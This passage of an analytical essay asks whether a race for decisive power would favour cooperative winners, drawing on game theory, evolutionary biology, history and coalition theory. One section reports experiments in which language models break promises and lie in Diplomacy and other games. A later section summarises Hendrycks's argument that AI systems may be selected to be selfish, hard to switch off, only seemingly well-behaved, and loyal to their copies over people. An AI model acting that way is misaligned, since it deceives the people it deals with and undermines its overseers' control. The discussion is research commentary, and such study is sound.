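But people also choose partners for what they can provide. An ally who promises 100 ships but has a 50% chance of breaking the promise is worth 50 ships on average, which is more than a perfectly honest ally with 30. People also need a better partner available before they leave the one they have, and the number of possible partners may fall from a dozen early in a race to two near the end.

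### Coalitions against bullies

Weak people who can't leave a bully may be able to combine against him. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm argued in *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999) that nomadic hunter-gatherers stay roughly equal by actively restraining anyone who tries to dominate. When a man boasts or gives orders, the others mock him, ignore him or move away, and if he becomes violent they may kill him. Boehm called this a *reverse dominance hierarchy*, in which the weak jointly dominate the strong. Richard Lee, an anthropologist who lived among the Ju/'hoansi of the Kalahari, recorded that one community ambushed a man who had killed three people. After he died, men and women stabbed his body with spears so that they all shared responsibility.

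In *The Goodness Paradox* (2019), the primatologist Richard Wrangham argues that such killings changed human nature. According to his *execution hypothesis*, language let ordinary men plan to kill a tyrant together at little risk to themselves. He thinks that over some 300,000 years, these killings made humans much less prone than chimpanzees to *reactive aggression*, the hot-tempered kind. But he doesn't think they reduced *proactive aggression*, which is planned and cold, because executing a bully is itself proactive aggression and the people who organise it have to be good at planning violence.

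Sergey Gavrilets, a mathematical biologist, has modelled how coalitions of this kind could evolve. In a 2008 model with two colleagues, individuals become closer to those who help them in fights, and under some conditions small alliances suddenly merge into one that includes the whole group. His 2012 model explains why a bystander might help a victim. A bully turns what he takes into more offspring, who compete with everyone else's, so each member of the group gains if somebody stops him, especially in a small group. A tendency to side with victims can then evolve, provided coalitions are very effective at beating bullies.

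That condition held among people with spears because a few of them could kill the strongest man in his sleep, but it would not hold if machines guarded a ruler day and night.

The historical claims are open to other objections:

- Many foragers were not equal. On the Pacific coast of North America, fishing societies had hereditary nobles and slaves. Manvir Singh and Luke Glowacki argued in 2022 that societies like these may also have been common in the distant past.
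- Nobody knows how often early humans executed bullies. Smaller faces and brow ridges fit Wrangham's account, but they have other possible explanations, such as women preferring gentler men.
- A coalition strong enough to kill a bully can also kill a heretic, a suspected witch or anyone who annoys it.
- Kings and emperors have ruled most people since states appeared. Farmers found it harder to walk away than nomads did, and rulers could store grain and pay soldiers with it.

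Boehm's evidence does support the first half of the optimists' story, in which people unite against someone who wants to dominate them. It's less clear that the winners are gentler people than the man they killed. (Whether groups of cooperators outcompete other groups is a separate question, for the next section.)

### When the next round is the last

Every form of reciprocity described so far depends on somebody being able to respond later. If two players know which round is the last, they have no reason to cooperate in it. They then have no reason to cooperate in the round before, since nothing they do there will change what happens in the last one, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* states the standard result that mutual defection is the only equilibrium when the number of rounds is fixed and known.

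Permanent supremacy creates a last round for the victor, because nobody else can ever retaliate. The prize in that round is also far larger than in any earlier one. In an ordinary repeated game, a player who cares more about the future has more reason to keep agreements. When supremacy is available, the same concern for the future can also be a reason to break them, because the benefits of supremacy lie in the future too.

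Suppose a loyal member of a coalition gets a fixed share of what a sole ruler would get, and both incomes last equally long. A member who tries to seize everything either succeeds or ends up with nothing. Betrayal then pays if

chance of success > loyal member's share

The length of the future doesn't affect whether a coup is worthwhile, because it multiplies the payoffs from a coup and from continued sharing equally. One of four equal partners gains on average from a coup with more than a 25% chance of success, and one of ten gains if the chance exceeds 10%. Members of a larger coalition therefore gain from a coup at lower odds, but such a coalition should also be harder to overthrow.

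The calculation assumes that four times as much power is four times as good. Most people would find a quarter of the world's wealth nearly as satisfying as all of it. Someone who valued the quarter at 90% of the whole would need a better than 90% chance of success to risk it for everything. The partners to worry about are therefore those who always want more, perhaps because they want to remake the whole world for a cause. These partners may still be honest about smaller matters.

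One reply is that contenders don't know which round is last. If helping takes 1 point from the helper and gives the partner 3, two players can keep cooperating even when each round has a 60% chance of being the last. But a successful coup ends the game, and its planner chooses when. Uncertainty then helps cooperation only by making the planner less sure of success. That uncertainty may also be one-sided, since a contender secretly close to a breakthrough knows more about the timing than its partners do.

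Allies might also foresee the betrayal and refuse to help. If they were certain of it, they would have no reason to help unless the contender accepted limits that it couldn't later remove. (A later section considers whether such limits would survive victory.) But suppose three contenders in ten are ruthless and nobody can tell which. Potential allies can refuse everyone or accept a 30% risk, and neither choice favours honest contenders over ruthless ones. If the alternative is conquest by a common enemy, they may accept the risk.

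In practice, people cooperate for a while even when they know the end is coming. In 1982, the economists David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson explained how this could be rational. If there is even a small chance that the other player really follows tit-for-tat, a selfish player can profit by pretending to follow it too and defecting near the end. This explains why alliances can form before a last round and why their members should worry as it approaches.

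### Trustworthiness and its imitation

The remaining reply is that some dispositions are hard to fake. The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions within Reason* (1988) that guilt and affection make people keep promises even when cheating would pay, and that blushes and other involuntary signs let others see this disposition. In an experiment he published with two psychologists in 1993, strangers talked for half an hour, then played a prisoner's dilemma once and predicted each other's choices. Of the players whose partners expected them to defect, a little over half did, compared with about a quarter of all players.

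A 2016 study by Jillian Jordan and colleagues gives more reason for hope. People who agreed to help without first checking what it would cost them won more trust than people who checked, and were in fact more trustworthy. An impostor would find this signal hard to send, because he relies on calculating when helping benefits him and would have to stop.

But the stakes in both experiments were a few dollars. A signal separates honest people from impostors only if impostors would lose more than they gain by sending it, and few losses would outweigh gaining control of the whole world. People are also poor at spotting ordinary lies. In a 2006 review of about 200 studies, Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo found that people were right 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Someone who has spent decades seeking power has had more practice at deceiving than the students in these studies.

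A long record of kept promises is weaker evidence of trustworthiness than it seems, because a kept promise is informative only if the contender could have gained by breaking it. If half of all contenders always keep their promises and the ruthless half keep 90% of theirs, 20 kept promises lower the chance that a contender is ruthless from 50% to about 11%. But if the ruthless break a promise only when the gain is large enough, and none of the 20 offered such a gain, they also keep all 20 and the chance stays at 50%.

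Reputation therefore removes impulsive cheats but leaves patient ones, much as the executions Wrangham describes removed hot-tempered bullies but left planners. Reputation does still make contenders behave better while they are competing.

Players might cooperate more if they were better judges of character. In *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues simulated players that infer one another's motives. If Alice refuses to help Bob, an observer considers whether she is selfish or has reason to think that Bob is. These players drove out tit-for-tat and other fixed strategies, and cooperated in a wider range of conditions. However, none of the selfish players in the main simulations built up a good record in order to exploit it later. The successful players also cared only about those they believed to be like themselves, so even accurate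 trust didn't make them care about everyone.

### Who gets power at work

Anderson and colleagues (2020) tested whether nasty people gain more power at work. Their two studies measured students' personalities before their careers began and their power at work about 14 years later. People who were disagreeable, meaning aggressive, selfish and manipulative, had gained no more power than others. Their more dominant behavior helped them, but being less generous and considerate hurt them about as much. Extraverts did gain power.

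This finding contradicts the belief that people must be ruthless to get ahead, but it gives premise 3 little support. If disagreeable people rise as often as everyone else, the winners are, on average, as disagreeable as the entrants.

Other research finds that dominance helps. Joey Cheng and colleagues reported in 2013 that in small groups of strangers, people gained influence by intimidating others as well as by seeming skilled and helpful. A 2019 review by Karen Landay and colleagues found that people with psychopathic tendencies were slightly more likely to become leaders but slightly worse at leading. In a 2017 study of survey data from dozens of countries, Hemant Kakkar and Niro Sivanathan found that people preferred dominant leaders more when the economy was uncertain. A race for decisive power could strengthen that preference, since it would probably frighten people much more than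 a recession does.

None of these studies observed anyone seizing control of a country. An office bully is restrained by a boss, a personnel department, the law and colleagues who can find other jobs. Without those restraints, aggression might be more effective.

### Experiments with language models

AI agents make it possible to compare ways of supporting cooperation while keeping the players the same. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, had six language models from 2024 and 2025 play four games in which selfishness hurts everyone, including the prisoner's dilemma. They told each model to maximise its own points and tried several arrangements:

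- **Repetition:** the same players meet again, with an 80% chance of another round each time.
- **Reputation:** players get new partners each round and see their recent history. In a fuller version, they also see the histories of their partners' past partners.
- **Mediation:** players can hand their decision to a third party whose plan is public.
- **Contracts:** players agree on payments that depend on what each one does.

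In the table, 0 is the result if everyone defects and 1 is the result if everyone cooperates. The last column assumes that users gradually switch to whichever models earn more.

| Arrangement | Average result | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, fuller history | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Reputation, partner's history only | 0.32 | not calculated |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
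| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Selection greatly increased cooperation in the arrangements where Tewolde and colleagues could calculate its effect. Without any arrangement, selection eliminated GPT-4o, the only model that often cooperated. So competition can favour cooperative conduct, as premise 3 claims, but only under rules that make cooperation profitable. The models mostly gave self-interest as the reason for their choices, so the results are little evidence on whether competition favours good values. The contracts were also enforced automatically, unlike any contract between great powers.

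Reputation did worst of the four, and premise 3 depends heavily on it. The models even cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no history. Tewolde suggests in a later post, *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, that the models may find a contract easier to understand than a list of past moves, and that they lacked a shared norm for interpreting the list. He adds that other versions of reputation might do better, and that agents who cooperate well with one another may collude against outsiders.

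The board game Diplomacy is closer to a race for supremacy. Seven players each run a European power before the First World War and compete for territory, and nothing binds them to their deals. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, had language models play France against six copies of a weaker model. In the games they checked for promise-keeping, Gemini-2.5-Flash broke 35% of its promises and Kimi-K2 broke 51%. The two models' average scores in the main tests were almost the same, at 39.5 and 40.6.

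Deception therefore did not clearly help over whole games, but this was not a direct test, because the two models differ in many other ways. Some broken promises were also probably blunders, since the models often gave orders that the rules don't allow. In a separate experiment, a player whom everyone regarded as an enemy had one round of talks to win the others over. Lying worked more often than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. But these tactics were tried on only one fairly weak model, and the experiment stopped before the model could discover the lies and retaliate.

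OpenAI's model o3 stayed on good terms with other players even as its army grew, but this may also have hurt its results. When Duffy and colleagues banned negotiation, o3 beat Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points, but when they allowed it, o3's lead was only 0.65 points, too small to distinguish from chance. They suggest that o3 may have avoided taking territory from its allies.

The number of lies can be a misleading measure of the harm they do. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found this in *When Agents Lie*, using ten-round games where models announced their moves beforehand. In a game about splitting a restaurant bill, two groups of identical models broke their word over 96% of the time. One group announced expensive meals but ordered cheap ones, so its lies hurt nobody and its members did well. The other ordered expensive meals and did badly. When different models played together, some treated announcements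 as commitments and others didn't. The resulting gaps in earnings appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten, even though the models could see who had broken their word and rated how much they trusted one another.

*Age of LLM* (2026) describes a game with a true last round. Fifteen models played 54 one-on-one matches in which either side could win outright, usually by building a nuclear weapon first. Accepting an offer of peace would end the match in a draw. The models negotiated constantly, but a player accepted such an offer only once. Their distrust was reasonable, because they were instructed to pursue victory, and launches were secret and possible even during a ceasefire.

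## Selection between groups and hostility to outsiders

Most contenders for decisive power are groups, and a group can benefit when members act against their own interests to help it, as when soldiers hold their ground instead of running away. In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin suggested that tribes with many brave, sympathetic and faithful members would defeat tribes with few. If so, premise 3 might hold for groups even though reputation often fails to stop ruthless individuals.

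But a coward in a brave tribe does even better than its brave members, because he shares the victory without facing the danger. Biologists call this process *multilevel selection* because selection acts at once on individuals within groups and on groups competing with one another. Cooperators gain overall only if selection between groups has a larger effect than selection within them.

### Adding up the two effects

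In the early 1970s the geneticist George Price published an equation that separates the two effects:

average fitness × Δ*P* = Cov(*W*, *p*) + E(*W* × Δ*p*)

Fitness means number of offspring, *P* is the share of cooperators in the whole population, and Δ is the change over one generation. Each group has its own share of cooperators, *p*, and average fitness, *W*.

- Cov(*W*, *p*) is the between-group term. It is positive if groups with more cooperators have more offspring.
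- E(*W* × Δ*p*) is the within-group term. It averages the change in the cooperators' share inside each group, counting faster-growing groups for more. It is negative if cooperators have fewer offspring than the other members of their own group.

Suppose there are two groups of ten, with eight cooperators in the first and two in the second. Each member's fitness is 2 plus 4 times their group's share of cooperators, minus 1 if they cooperate. A member who cooperates gets back only 0.4 of the 1 they lose, so cooperating lowers their fitness by 0.6.

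| | First group | Second group | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators at the start | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Offspring per cooperator | 4.2 | 1.8 | |
| Offspring per non-cooperator | 5.2 | 2.8 | |
| All offspring | 44 | 26 | 70 |
| Cooperators among the offspring | 76% | 14% | 53% |

The share of cooperators falls within each group but rises overall, because the group with more of them grows faster. The between-group term is +0.27 and the within-group term is −0.16. Dividing their sum by the average fitness of 3.5 gives an overall rise of about three percentage points.

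The result depends on how much the groups differ. If they start with six and four cooperators instead, the between-group term shrinks to 0.03, the within-group term falls to −0.24, and the overall share of cooperators drops from 50% to 44%.

### After the last rival has gone

If the first group absorbs the second and fills its land with its own offspring, only one group is left, so the between-group term is zero and nothing offsets the loss within the group. Under the same rules, a lone group that starts with 80% cooperators is less than half cooperators after six generations and about 20% after ten.

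According to Premise 3, competition favours cooperators, but victory ends that competition. The fourteenth-century historian Ibn Khaldun described something similar among the dynasties of North Africa. Desert tribes with strong solidarity conquered the cities, but their descendants grew up in comfort and lost that solidarity. He thought a dynasty usually lasted about three generations. In his account, upbringing caused the loss, so it could happen much faster than genetic change.

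The decline isn't inevitable, because a group can suppress competition among its members. Most cells in an animal's body can pass on their genes only through its eggs or sperm, so a cancer that outgrows its neighbours usually dies with the animal. Honeybee workers eat most of the eggs that other workers lay. A winning coalition could use courts, audits and elections for the same purpose. It has the strongest reason to set them up while it still has rivals, since a coalition that breaks up while competing with them loses.

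### Is this just kin selection?

Many biologists dislike talk of group selection. In papers from 2007 onwards, Stuart West, Ashleigh Griffin and Andy Gardner argued that it makes the same predictions as kin selection, the older theory that animals help others who carry the same genes. Kin selection uses a condition known as Hamilton's rule. A costly way of helping spreads if

relatedness × benefit > cost

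Relatedness measures how much more likely the recipient is to carry the trait than a random member of the population. In the example, relatedness within a group is 0.36, counting the cooperator as one of the recipients. Each cooperator gives up 1 and provides a total benefit of 4. Since 0.36 × 4 = 1.44, which is more than 1, cooperation should spread. Multiplying the surplus of 0.44 by the trait's variance of 0.25 gives 0.11, the same as the sum of the two terms of the Price equation.

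Some researchers dispute that the two methods always agree. Martin Nowak, Corina Tarnita and E. O. Wilson attacked the theory behind Hamilton's rule in 2010, and 137 researchers signed a reply defending it. The equivalence is useful for understanding coalitions because it shows who benefits. Competition between groups favours sacrifices for people likely to share the trait, and there is no reason for those sacrifices to extend to everyone else.

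Selection can even favour harming outsiders. Relatedness is measured relative to the whole population, so if the members of a group are more related to each other than average, they must be less related than average to outsiders. In the example, relatedness to the other group is −0.36. A trait that lowers its bearer's fitness by 1 and the other group's by 3, without affecting the rest of the bearer's own group, would spread because 0.36 × 3 = 1.08, which is greater than 1.

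With ten groups that differ as much, relatedness to any one rival is only −0.04, and the same trait would have to destroy more than 25 to spread. This is because most of the relative advantage from harming one rival goes to the eight bystanders, whereas with only two groups there are no bystanders to share it. Spite therefore becomes more rewarding as the number of contenders falls, as happens towards the end of a race.

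### War among hunter-gatherers

Real human groups differ from each other much less than the groups in the example, so competition between groups has to be intense to outweigh competition within them. In *Did Warfare Among Ancestral Hunter-Gatherers Affect the Evolution of Human Social Behaviors?* (2009), the economist Samuel Bowles assessed whether prehistoric wars were frequent and deadly enough for this.

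In his model, altruists bear a cost that makes their group more likely to win wars. The winner of a war takes the loser's territory, doubles in size and splits in two, while the loser disappears. Altruism can spread if its cost is below

2*kλ* × (*F* ÷ (1 − *F*) + 1 ÷ *n*)

where *k* is the chance of such a war in each generation, *λ* is how steeply the chance of winning rises with the share of altruists, *F* is the fraction of genetic variation that lies between groups, and *n* is the number of people in one generation of a group. The cost is a fraction of an average person's fitness.

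Bowles estimated *k* from the causes of death recorded in 15 archaeological and 8 ethnographic sources. War caused about 14% of deaths on average, ranging from none at a site in Niger to 46% at a cemetery in ancient Nubia. The median estimate of *F* was about 0.075, compared with 0.36 in the example above. He could not measure *λ*, so he mostly assumed it was 2, which means that a group with ten percentage points more altruists than its enemy wins about 60% of the time.

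Arnhem Land in northern Australia has data on both genes and warfare for peoples who lived near one another. His formula gives these limits with groups of 26:

| People | Deaths due to war | Highest cost at which altruism spreads |
|---|---|---|
| Murngin | 21% | 13.3% |
| Tiwi | 10% | 6.4% |
| Anbara | 4.5% | 2.9% |

Even 3% is a large sacrifice by evolutionary standards. Without competition between groups, a trait that required this sacrifice would fall from 90% of a population to 10% in about 150 generations.

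The estimate is robust to fairly large errors in its inputs. With 14% of deaths due to war and *F* at 0.075, the formula gives a maximum cost of about 13%. If both the share of deaths due to war and the assumed value of *λ* are halved, the maximum is still just over 3%.

The errors could be large, however. Bowles notes that archaeologists may be keener to publish a skeleton with an arrowhead in it than one without, and that bones often don't show whether the killer was an enemy or a neighbour. Other biases lead to undercounting of war deaths. Fewer than a third of the arrows in wounds treated by US Army surgeons in the nineteenth century had struck bone, so many victims of ancient wars would have had no marks on their skeletons.

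Some researchers doubt that early foragers fought many wars. In 2013, Douglas Fry and Patrik Söderberg examined 148 lethal incidents in 21 mobile forager societies. Individuals acting alone committed more than half of them, and nearly half came from one people, the Tiwi. *On the use of evolutionary mismatch theories in debating human prosociality* adds that the case for constant ancient warfare relies on the disputed assumption that Ice Age foragers lived like recent ones. Glowacki writes in *Myths About the Evolution of War* that the debate is heated partly because many people assume that a warlike or peaceful past has important implications for human nature today.

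Fighting may also be less selfless than the model assumes. *A model for warfare in stratified small-scale societies* describes research that treats men as raiding for their own reproductive benefit, much as male chimpanzees do. If raiders kept enough of the proceeds, war could have favoured ambitious men without favouring self-sacrifice. Even where fighters did make sacrifices, kin selection may be enough to explain them. *Intrafamily and intragenomic conflicts in human warfare* credits Laurent Lehmann and Marcus Feldman with showing that kin selection could favour bravery even in large groups whose members are only distantly related.

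Bowles claims that war could have spread costly altruism, not that it did. He adds that the same process should be stronger for customs and beliefs than for genes, because groups differ more in culture than in genes. Cultural selection is also more relevant to modern contenders, whose institutions can change within a few years.

### Friends inside, enemies outside

Darwin described tribesmen who were faithful to their own tribe. *Parochial cooperation* combines generosity towards members of one's own group with hostility to outsiders. In *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, Choi and Bowles (2007) simulated how these two traits could evolve together.

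The simulated people can be altruistic or selfish, and tolerant or hostile towards other groups, which makes four types. Altruists help their group at a loss to themselves. Tolerant people gain from peaceful dealings with tolerant members of other groups. Only hostile altruists fight, because selfish people won't risk their lives and tolerant people have no wish to fight outsiders.

The model has 20 groups of 26 people, and a quarter of each generation moves to another group chosen at random. Groups meet in pairs. If either group has many hostile members, the meeting is likely to turn hostile, and a hostile meeting is more likely to end in war when one side has many more fighters. In a war, 14% of the fighters on both sides die. Civilians on the losing side can die too, and the winners' offspring replace the dead.

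Neither trait does well alone. Altruists lose out to selfish members of their own group, and hostile people lose the benefits of peace. Together, the traits win wars. The simulated population spent most of its time in one of two conditions:

| | Warlike | Peaceful |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile altruists | about two thirds | 4% |
| Hostile meetings between groups | about three quarters | 24% |
| Most common type | hostile altruist | tolerant and selfish |

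In the warlike condition, 3.6% of the population died in war each generation. This is less than a third of the rate that ethnographic and archaeological evidence suggests for real foragers, so the simulation doesn't depend on an implausible amount of killing. Switches between the two conditions were rare but could take fewer than 200 generations, or about 5,000 years.

In the simulation, most people were either kind to their own group and dangerous to others, or peaceful and selfish. People who were generous and also tolerant of outsiders were uncommon in both conditions. This counts against premise 5, which needs winners of roughly that kind.

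But the simulation leaves out people who trade with peaceful neighbours and still defend themselves, as real people can. Its tolerant altruists never fight, even when another group attacks them. A group that did both might have the benefits of peace and also an army. The simulation therefore shows only that generosity towards outsiders loses to hostility when the generous people don't defend themselves.

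The same gap weakens an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum by Joao Fabiano and Diego Caleiro, who write that tolerant groups, however powerful, always lose to parochial ones. The simulation doesn't support a claim that strong. They argue more convincingly that merging everyone into one group wouldn't end parochialism, because families, friendships and the followers of particular leaders would become groups themselves. The winner of a race could then face competition between its own factions, which would reward loyalty to a faction more than loyalty to the whole.

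Both of Bowles's models assume that winners replace the losers they kill. *Conflict and social evolution*, a blog post, questions whether any society ever killed its enemies' women as well as the men. But when Choi and Bowles assumed instead that the victors killed fewer people and had children with the survivors, hostile altruism spread more easily, because the fighters fathered those children.

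The evidence from living people is less clear. In an experiment in Papua New Guinea, people gave more to members of their own language group. When someone treated a member of that group meanly, they punished the offender more harshly if the offender was an outsider. But *The demography of human warfare can drive sex differences in altruism* calls the evidence mixed on whether generosity to insiders and hostility to outsiders go together. Nobody has found genes for either trait, and Choi and Bowles stress that teaching and experience can redirect or override hostility to outsiders. A coalition's enemies can therefore stop being its enemies, as France and Germany did after 1945.

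### War and the growth of states

The growth of some groups from villages into empires provides a test on a larger scale. The complexity scientist Peter Turchin thinks war drove much of this growth. Holding a large society together takes institutions that are burdensome to maintain, such as a bureaucracy or a religion that makes strangers trust one another. States without them tended to break up or be conquered by states that had them.

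In *War, space, and the evolution of Old World complex societies* (2013), Turchin, Currie and colleagues simulated this on a map of Africa and Eurasia from 1500 BCE to 1500 CE. In their model, states fight their neighbours, and winners can impose their institutions on the places they conquer. Institutions also decay on their own, and war is most intense where chariots and cavalry have spread. According to *Can math explain history*, a post on Turchin's website, the simulation accounted for two thirds of the variation in where large societies actually arose, but only 16% without the spread of military technology.

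A good fit to one map doesn't prove the mechanism, since horses could have helped empires grow by carrying messages and officials as well as soldiers. *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity* (Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2022) therefore used Seshat, a databank of past societies, to test 17 possible causes in more than 100,000 combinations. The best explanation combined productive farming with new military technology, especially iron weapons and cavalry.

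They could not measure how much war each society faced, so they used the variety and sophistication of its weapons as a substitute, as the Complexity Science Hub's *Blossoms through time* explains. A large state can afford better weapons, so growth might have led to better weapons, rather than the reverse. But Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues had found in *Rise of the war machines* (2021) that a state's size and quality of government had little effect on its military technology, which depended more on world population, contact between regions, and earlier inventions such as iron smelting. That makes reverse causation less likely, although both studies rely on the same databank.

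If Turchin is right, competition between groups favoured cooperation on an enormous scale, but people often cooperated under orders. Assyria could move armies and grain across the Near East, and it also deported whole populations and carved pictures of impaled prisoners on its palace walls. "Complexity" in these studies includes population, levels of government and infrastructure, none of which measures kindness.

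Basava (2025), in *Social complexity is not strongly predictive of indiscriminate killing of wartime enemies*, tested the connection more directly. She used ethnographic and historical records to code whom 73 societies killed in war. Societies with larger populations or more levels of government were not clearly more or less indiscriminate. A sample of 73 could miss a modest effect, but there is no sign here that the habits needed to run a large society make it gentler with its enemies. This result matters more to Premise 5 than the growth of empires does, because the premise concerns outsiders as well as members.

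### A race with few contenders and one winner

Evolutionary results depend on thousands of contests over many generations, whereas a race for decisive power might have four contenders, no offspring and one result. The Price equation still applies if each contender's share of final power replaces its number of offspring, but the numbers behave differently.

Suppose the first group in the example has a 60% chance of final victory and the second has 40%. The expected share of cooperators in the winning group is then 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 20%, or 56%, compared with 50% at the start. But the actual share will be either 80% or 20%, and if the less cooperative group wins, there is no later round to correct the result.

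Selection within groups may happen repeatedly, because people inside a contender compete for promotion and each round of promotions can favour those who put themselves first. During a race that lasts 20 years, a government or company might replace its leaders several times, while the final contest happens once. Selection against cooperators could therefore happen more often than selection for them. This is only a possibility, because organisations can also promote people for being good colleagues.

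The contenders may also be too similar for selection between them to have much effect. Leading AI companies hire from one another, read the same research and copy successful products. If they are about equally scrupulous and ambitious, competition between them can't select strongly for either trait, even if that trait helps a company win. Rival countries with different political systems probably differ more.

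Contenders made of AI systems could also differ from human groups in how much their members vary. A group of identical copies has no internal variation, so the within-group term is zero. Such a group could be as united as the cells of a body, with no selfish members to gain at the others' expense, although copies with different instructions or later training might diverge. That unity would make the group a formidable contender, but it wouldn't give the group any reason to care about people outside it.

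### The argument from ants and humans

Ivan Vendrov argues that cooperators outcompete power-seekers, and his main evidence is biomass, the total weight of living matter in a species or group of species. He sets aside plants, bacteria and fungi, which make up more than 99% of all biomass, because they are too slow or too small to control matter as animals do. Among the remaining species, he picks out humans and social insects as two great successes. He estimates that humans make up about half the biomass of large animals, and their livestock most of the rest. Ants, termites and other social insects make up about 2% of insect species but most insect biomass.

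Vendrov thinks ants and humans became dominant by cooperating in huge numbers, not by planning far ahead, which ants can't do. Humans also cooperate across time by inheriting languages, tools and methods from people long dead. He concludes that unusually cooperative beings, rather than power-seeking ones, may become dominant in the future, though he presents the argument as speculative.

Biomass is a poor measure of power, because livestock outweigh humans but control nothing. In a 2018 census of life on Earth, Yinon Bar-On, Rob Phillips and Ron Milo estimated that livestock make up about 60% of mammal biomass and humans about 36%. The list of successes is also selective, since African wild dogs hunt together, share their food and feed the sick, but only a few thousand survive.

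Vendrov also pointed out that language models, which learn from human culture, had overtaken AI systems trained by trial and error to pursue goals. That evidence is weaker now because developers use trial-and-error training to turn language models into agents.

A reader of Vendrov's essay raised a more basic objection, that every system of cooperators they could think of, from complex cells to tribes and insect colonies, had a boundary and rivals outside it. Argentine ants, for example, form supercolonies whose members mix freely over hundreds of kilometres, and which may be the largest cooperative societies of any animal. Where two supercolonies meet in southern California, their workers kill one another along the border. The species has also driven out many of the native ants.

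Vendrov replied that different species often help each other, and he is right that cooperation can cross group boundaries. Bees, for example, get nectar from flowers and carry their pollen. But each side gets something it needs, and one partner can become dependent on the other. Mitochondria, which supply our cells with energy, descend from free-living bacteria. They are now found in almost every complex organism, but they have lost most of their genes and can't live alone. A small country that joined a winning coalition might similarly prosper but have little say in it.

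The conditions Vendrov lists for cooperation make his argument hard to apply to decisive power. They include the presence of other powerful beings, and repeated encounters in which the parties can easily hurt but not easily destroy one another. A contender that gains permanent supremacy ends both conditions.

### Does selection favour selfish AI?

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, reached nearly the opposite conclusion in 2023. He argued that natural selection will act on AI systems because they meet its three requirements: they differ, new systems resemble earlier ones, and some spread more than others. He expects the systems that spread most to be selfish, by which he means they spread at others' expense, whether or not they intend to.

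Competition between companies and between armies would determine which AI agents spread. An AI agent told never to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught, so a less careful company's agent may earn more, and other companies may copy it. Agents that are hard to switch off, or that only seem useful, could spread for similar reasons. Hendrycks adds that several generations of AI systems could pass within minutes, while one human generation takes decades, so selection could change AI very quickly.

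He also thinks most of the processes that made people cooperative would fail to protect people from AI. An AI system has much more in common with its copies than with any person, so kin selection would favour loyalty among the copies. Mixed groups of people and AI systems would do well against rivals only as long as the people contributed something. If they didn't, groups of AI systems alone would win.

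The three requirements guarantee that selection happens, but not that it favours selfishness. The covariance in the Price equation can be positive or negative, depending on what gets rewarded. In the *CoopEval* experiments, selection pushed language models towards nearly full cooperation under binding contracts and eliminated the most cooperative model without such rules.

Hendrycks also makes the broader claim that selfish species usually have an advantage over species that are altruistic towards others. This is nearly true by definition if altruism means giving without any return, but it applies much less to species that gain by treating another species well. Dogs outnumber wolves by more than a thousand to one, largely because humans fed and bred the friendlier animals. For now, people also choose which AI systems to buy, copy and retrain, and most buyers don't want a system that cheats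 them.

Domestication worked because breeders could see how the animals behaved and the animals had no way to take over the breeding. Hendrycks expects companies to lose both advantages as AI systems learn to seem better behaved than they are and do more of the work of designing their successors. How soon that happens, if it does, depends on how well people can inspect the systems and on who keeps the authority to choose their successors.

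One remedy he considers is a coalition of AI systems against any system trying to dominate, like the foragers who combined against bullies. Such a coalition could prevent one ruthless system from winning. Whether it would also protect people depends on whether its members counted them as part of the group.

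## How large a coalition stays after it wins

A coalition may stop counting some people as members once it has no rival left to beat. Premise 4 is that the winning coalition stays broad. Once it has decisive power, outside rivals and the fear of retaliation no longer hold it together, so only relations among its members can.

### The size principle

In *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962), the political scientist William Riker gave the classic reason to expect a coalition to shrink. Suppose five equally strong parties compete for a prize of 100, and any three of them can take it. If all five share it equally, each gets 20. If only three share it, each gets about 33, so any three gain by dropping the other two. They stop there because two can't win. The three form a *minimal winning coalition*, one that would no longer win if any member left.

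Principia Cybernetica Web's *Size Principle* quotes two versions of Riker's principle. In the theorem, only minimal winning coalitions form when one side's gain is another's loss and the players are rational, fully informed and able to pay one another. The looser version, for real politics, is that people make coalitions as large as they believe they need to win and no larger.

People who are unsure of winning recruit extra partners as insurance, and they no longer need those partners once they have won. A coalition should therefore be broadest during the struggle and start to shrink once it wins. The alliance against Napoleon nearly split in this way. In January 1815, less than a year after he first abdicated, Britain and Austria signed a secret treaty with defeated France against their own allies, Prussia and Russia, in a quarrel over Saxony and Poland. The four victors settled the quarrel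 without fighting.

Political scientists disagree about how widely the theorem applies. In *On the Size of Winning Coalitions*, Shepsle (1974) answered one critic and judged the principle favourably. In *Hollow Victory*, Hardin (1976) argued that Riker's proof works only for a very restricted class of games, and that votes in the US House of Representatives overwhelmingly violate the principle. Members of Congress often pass bills by far more votes than they need, probably because many bills don't divide a fixed prize, so extra supporters don't reduce what the others get.

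Surplus members can also be useful. When a coalition government has exactly the votes it needs in parliament, each of its parties can threaten to bring it down. Adding a spare party weakens all those threats.

Whether the size principle applies to decisive power depends on what the winners want from that power. If they want wealth, and AI makes everyone richer, they aren't dividing a fixed prize, so they can keep extra members. But if they want the final say over how the world is run, each extra member leaves the others with less say.

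### Paying a few or pleasing many

If a coalition shrinks after it wins, how far it shrinks matters. *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow, explains why with *selectorate theory*. In this theory, a ruler needs a certain number of essential supporters to stay in office, and can reward them with private payments or with public goods that benefit everyone.

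Suppose a ruler can spend $1 million either on payments to essential supporters or on a water system worth $500 to each person in the country. Ten supporters would get $100,000 each and prefer the payments, but 100,000 supporters would get only $10 each and prefer the water. The ruler switches from payments to water at 2,000 supporters, when each payment would be $500. Even if everyone is selfish, a ruler who depends on many people provides for the public because bribing them all would cost too much.

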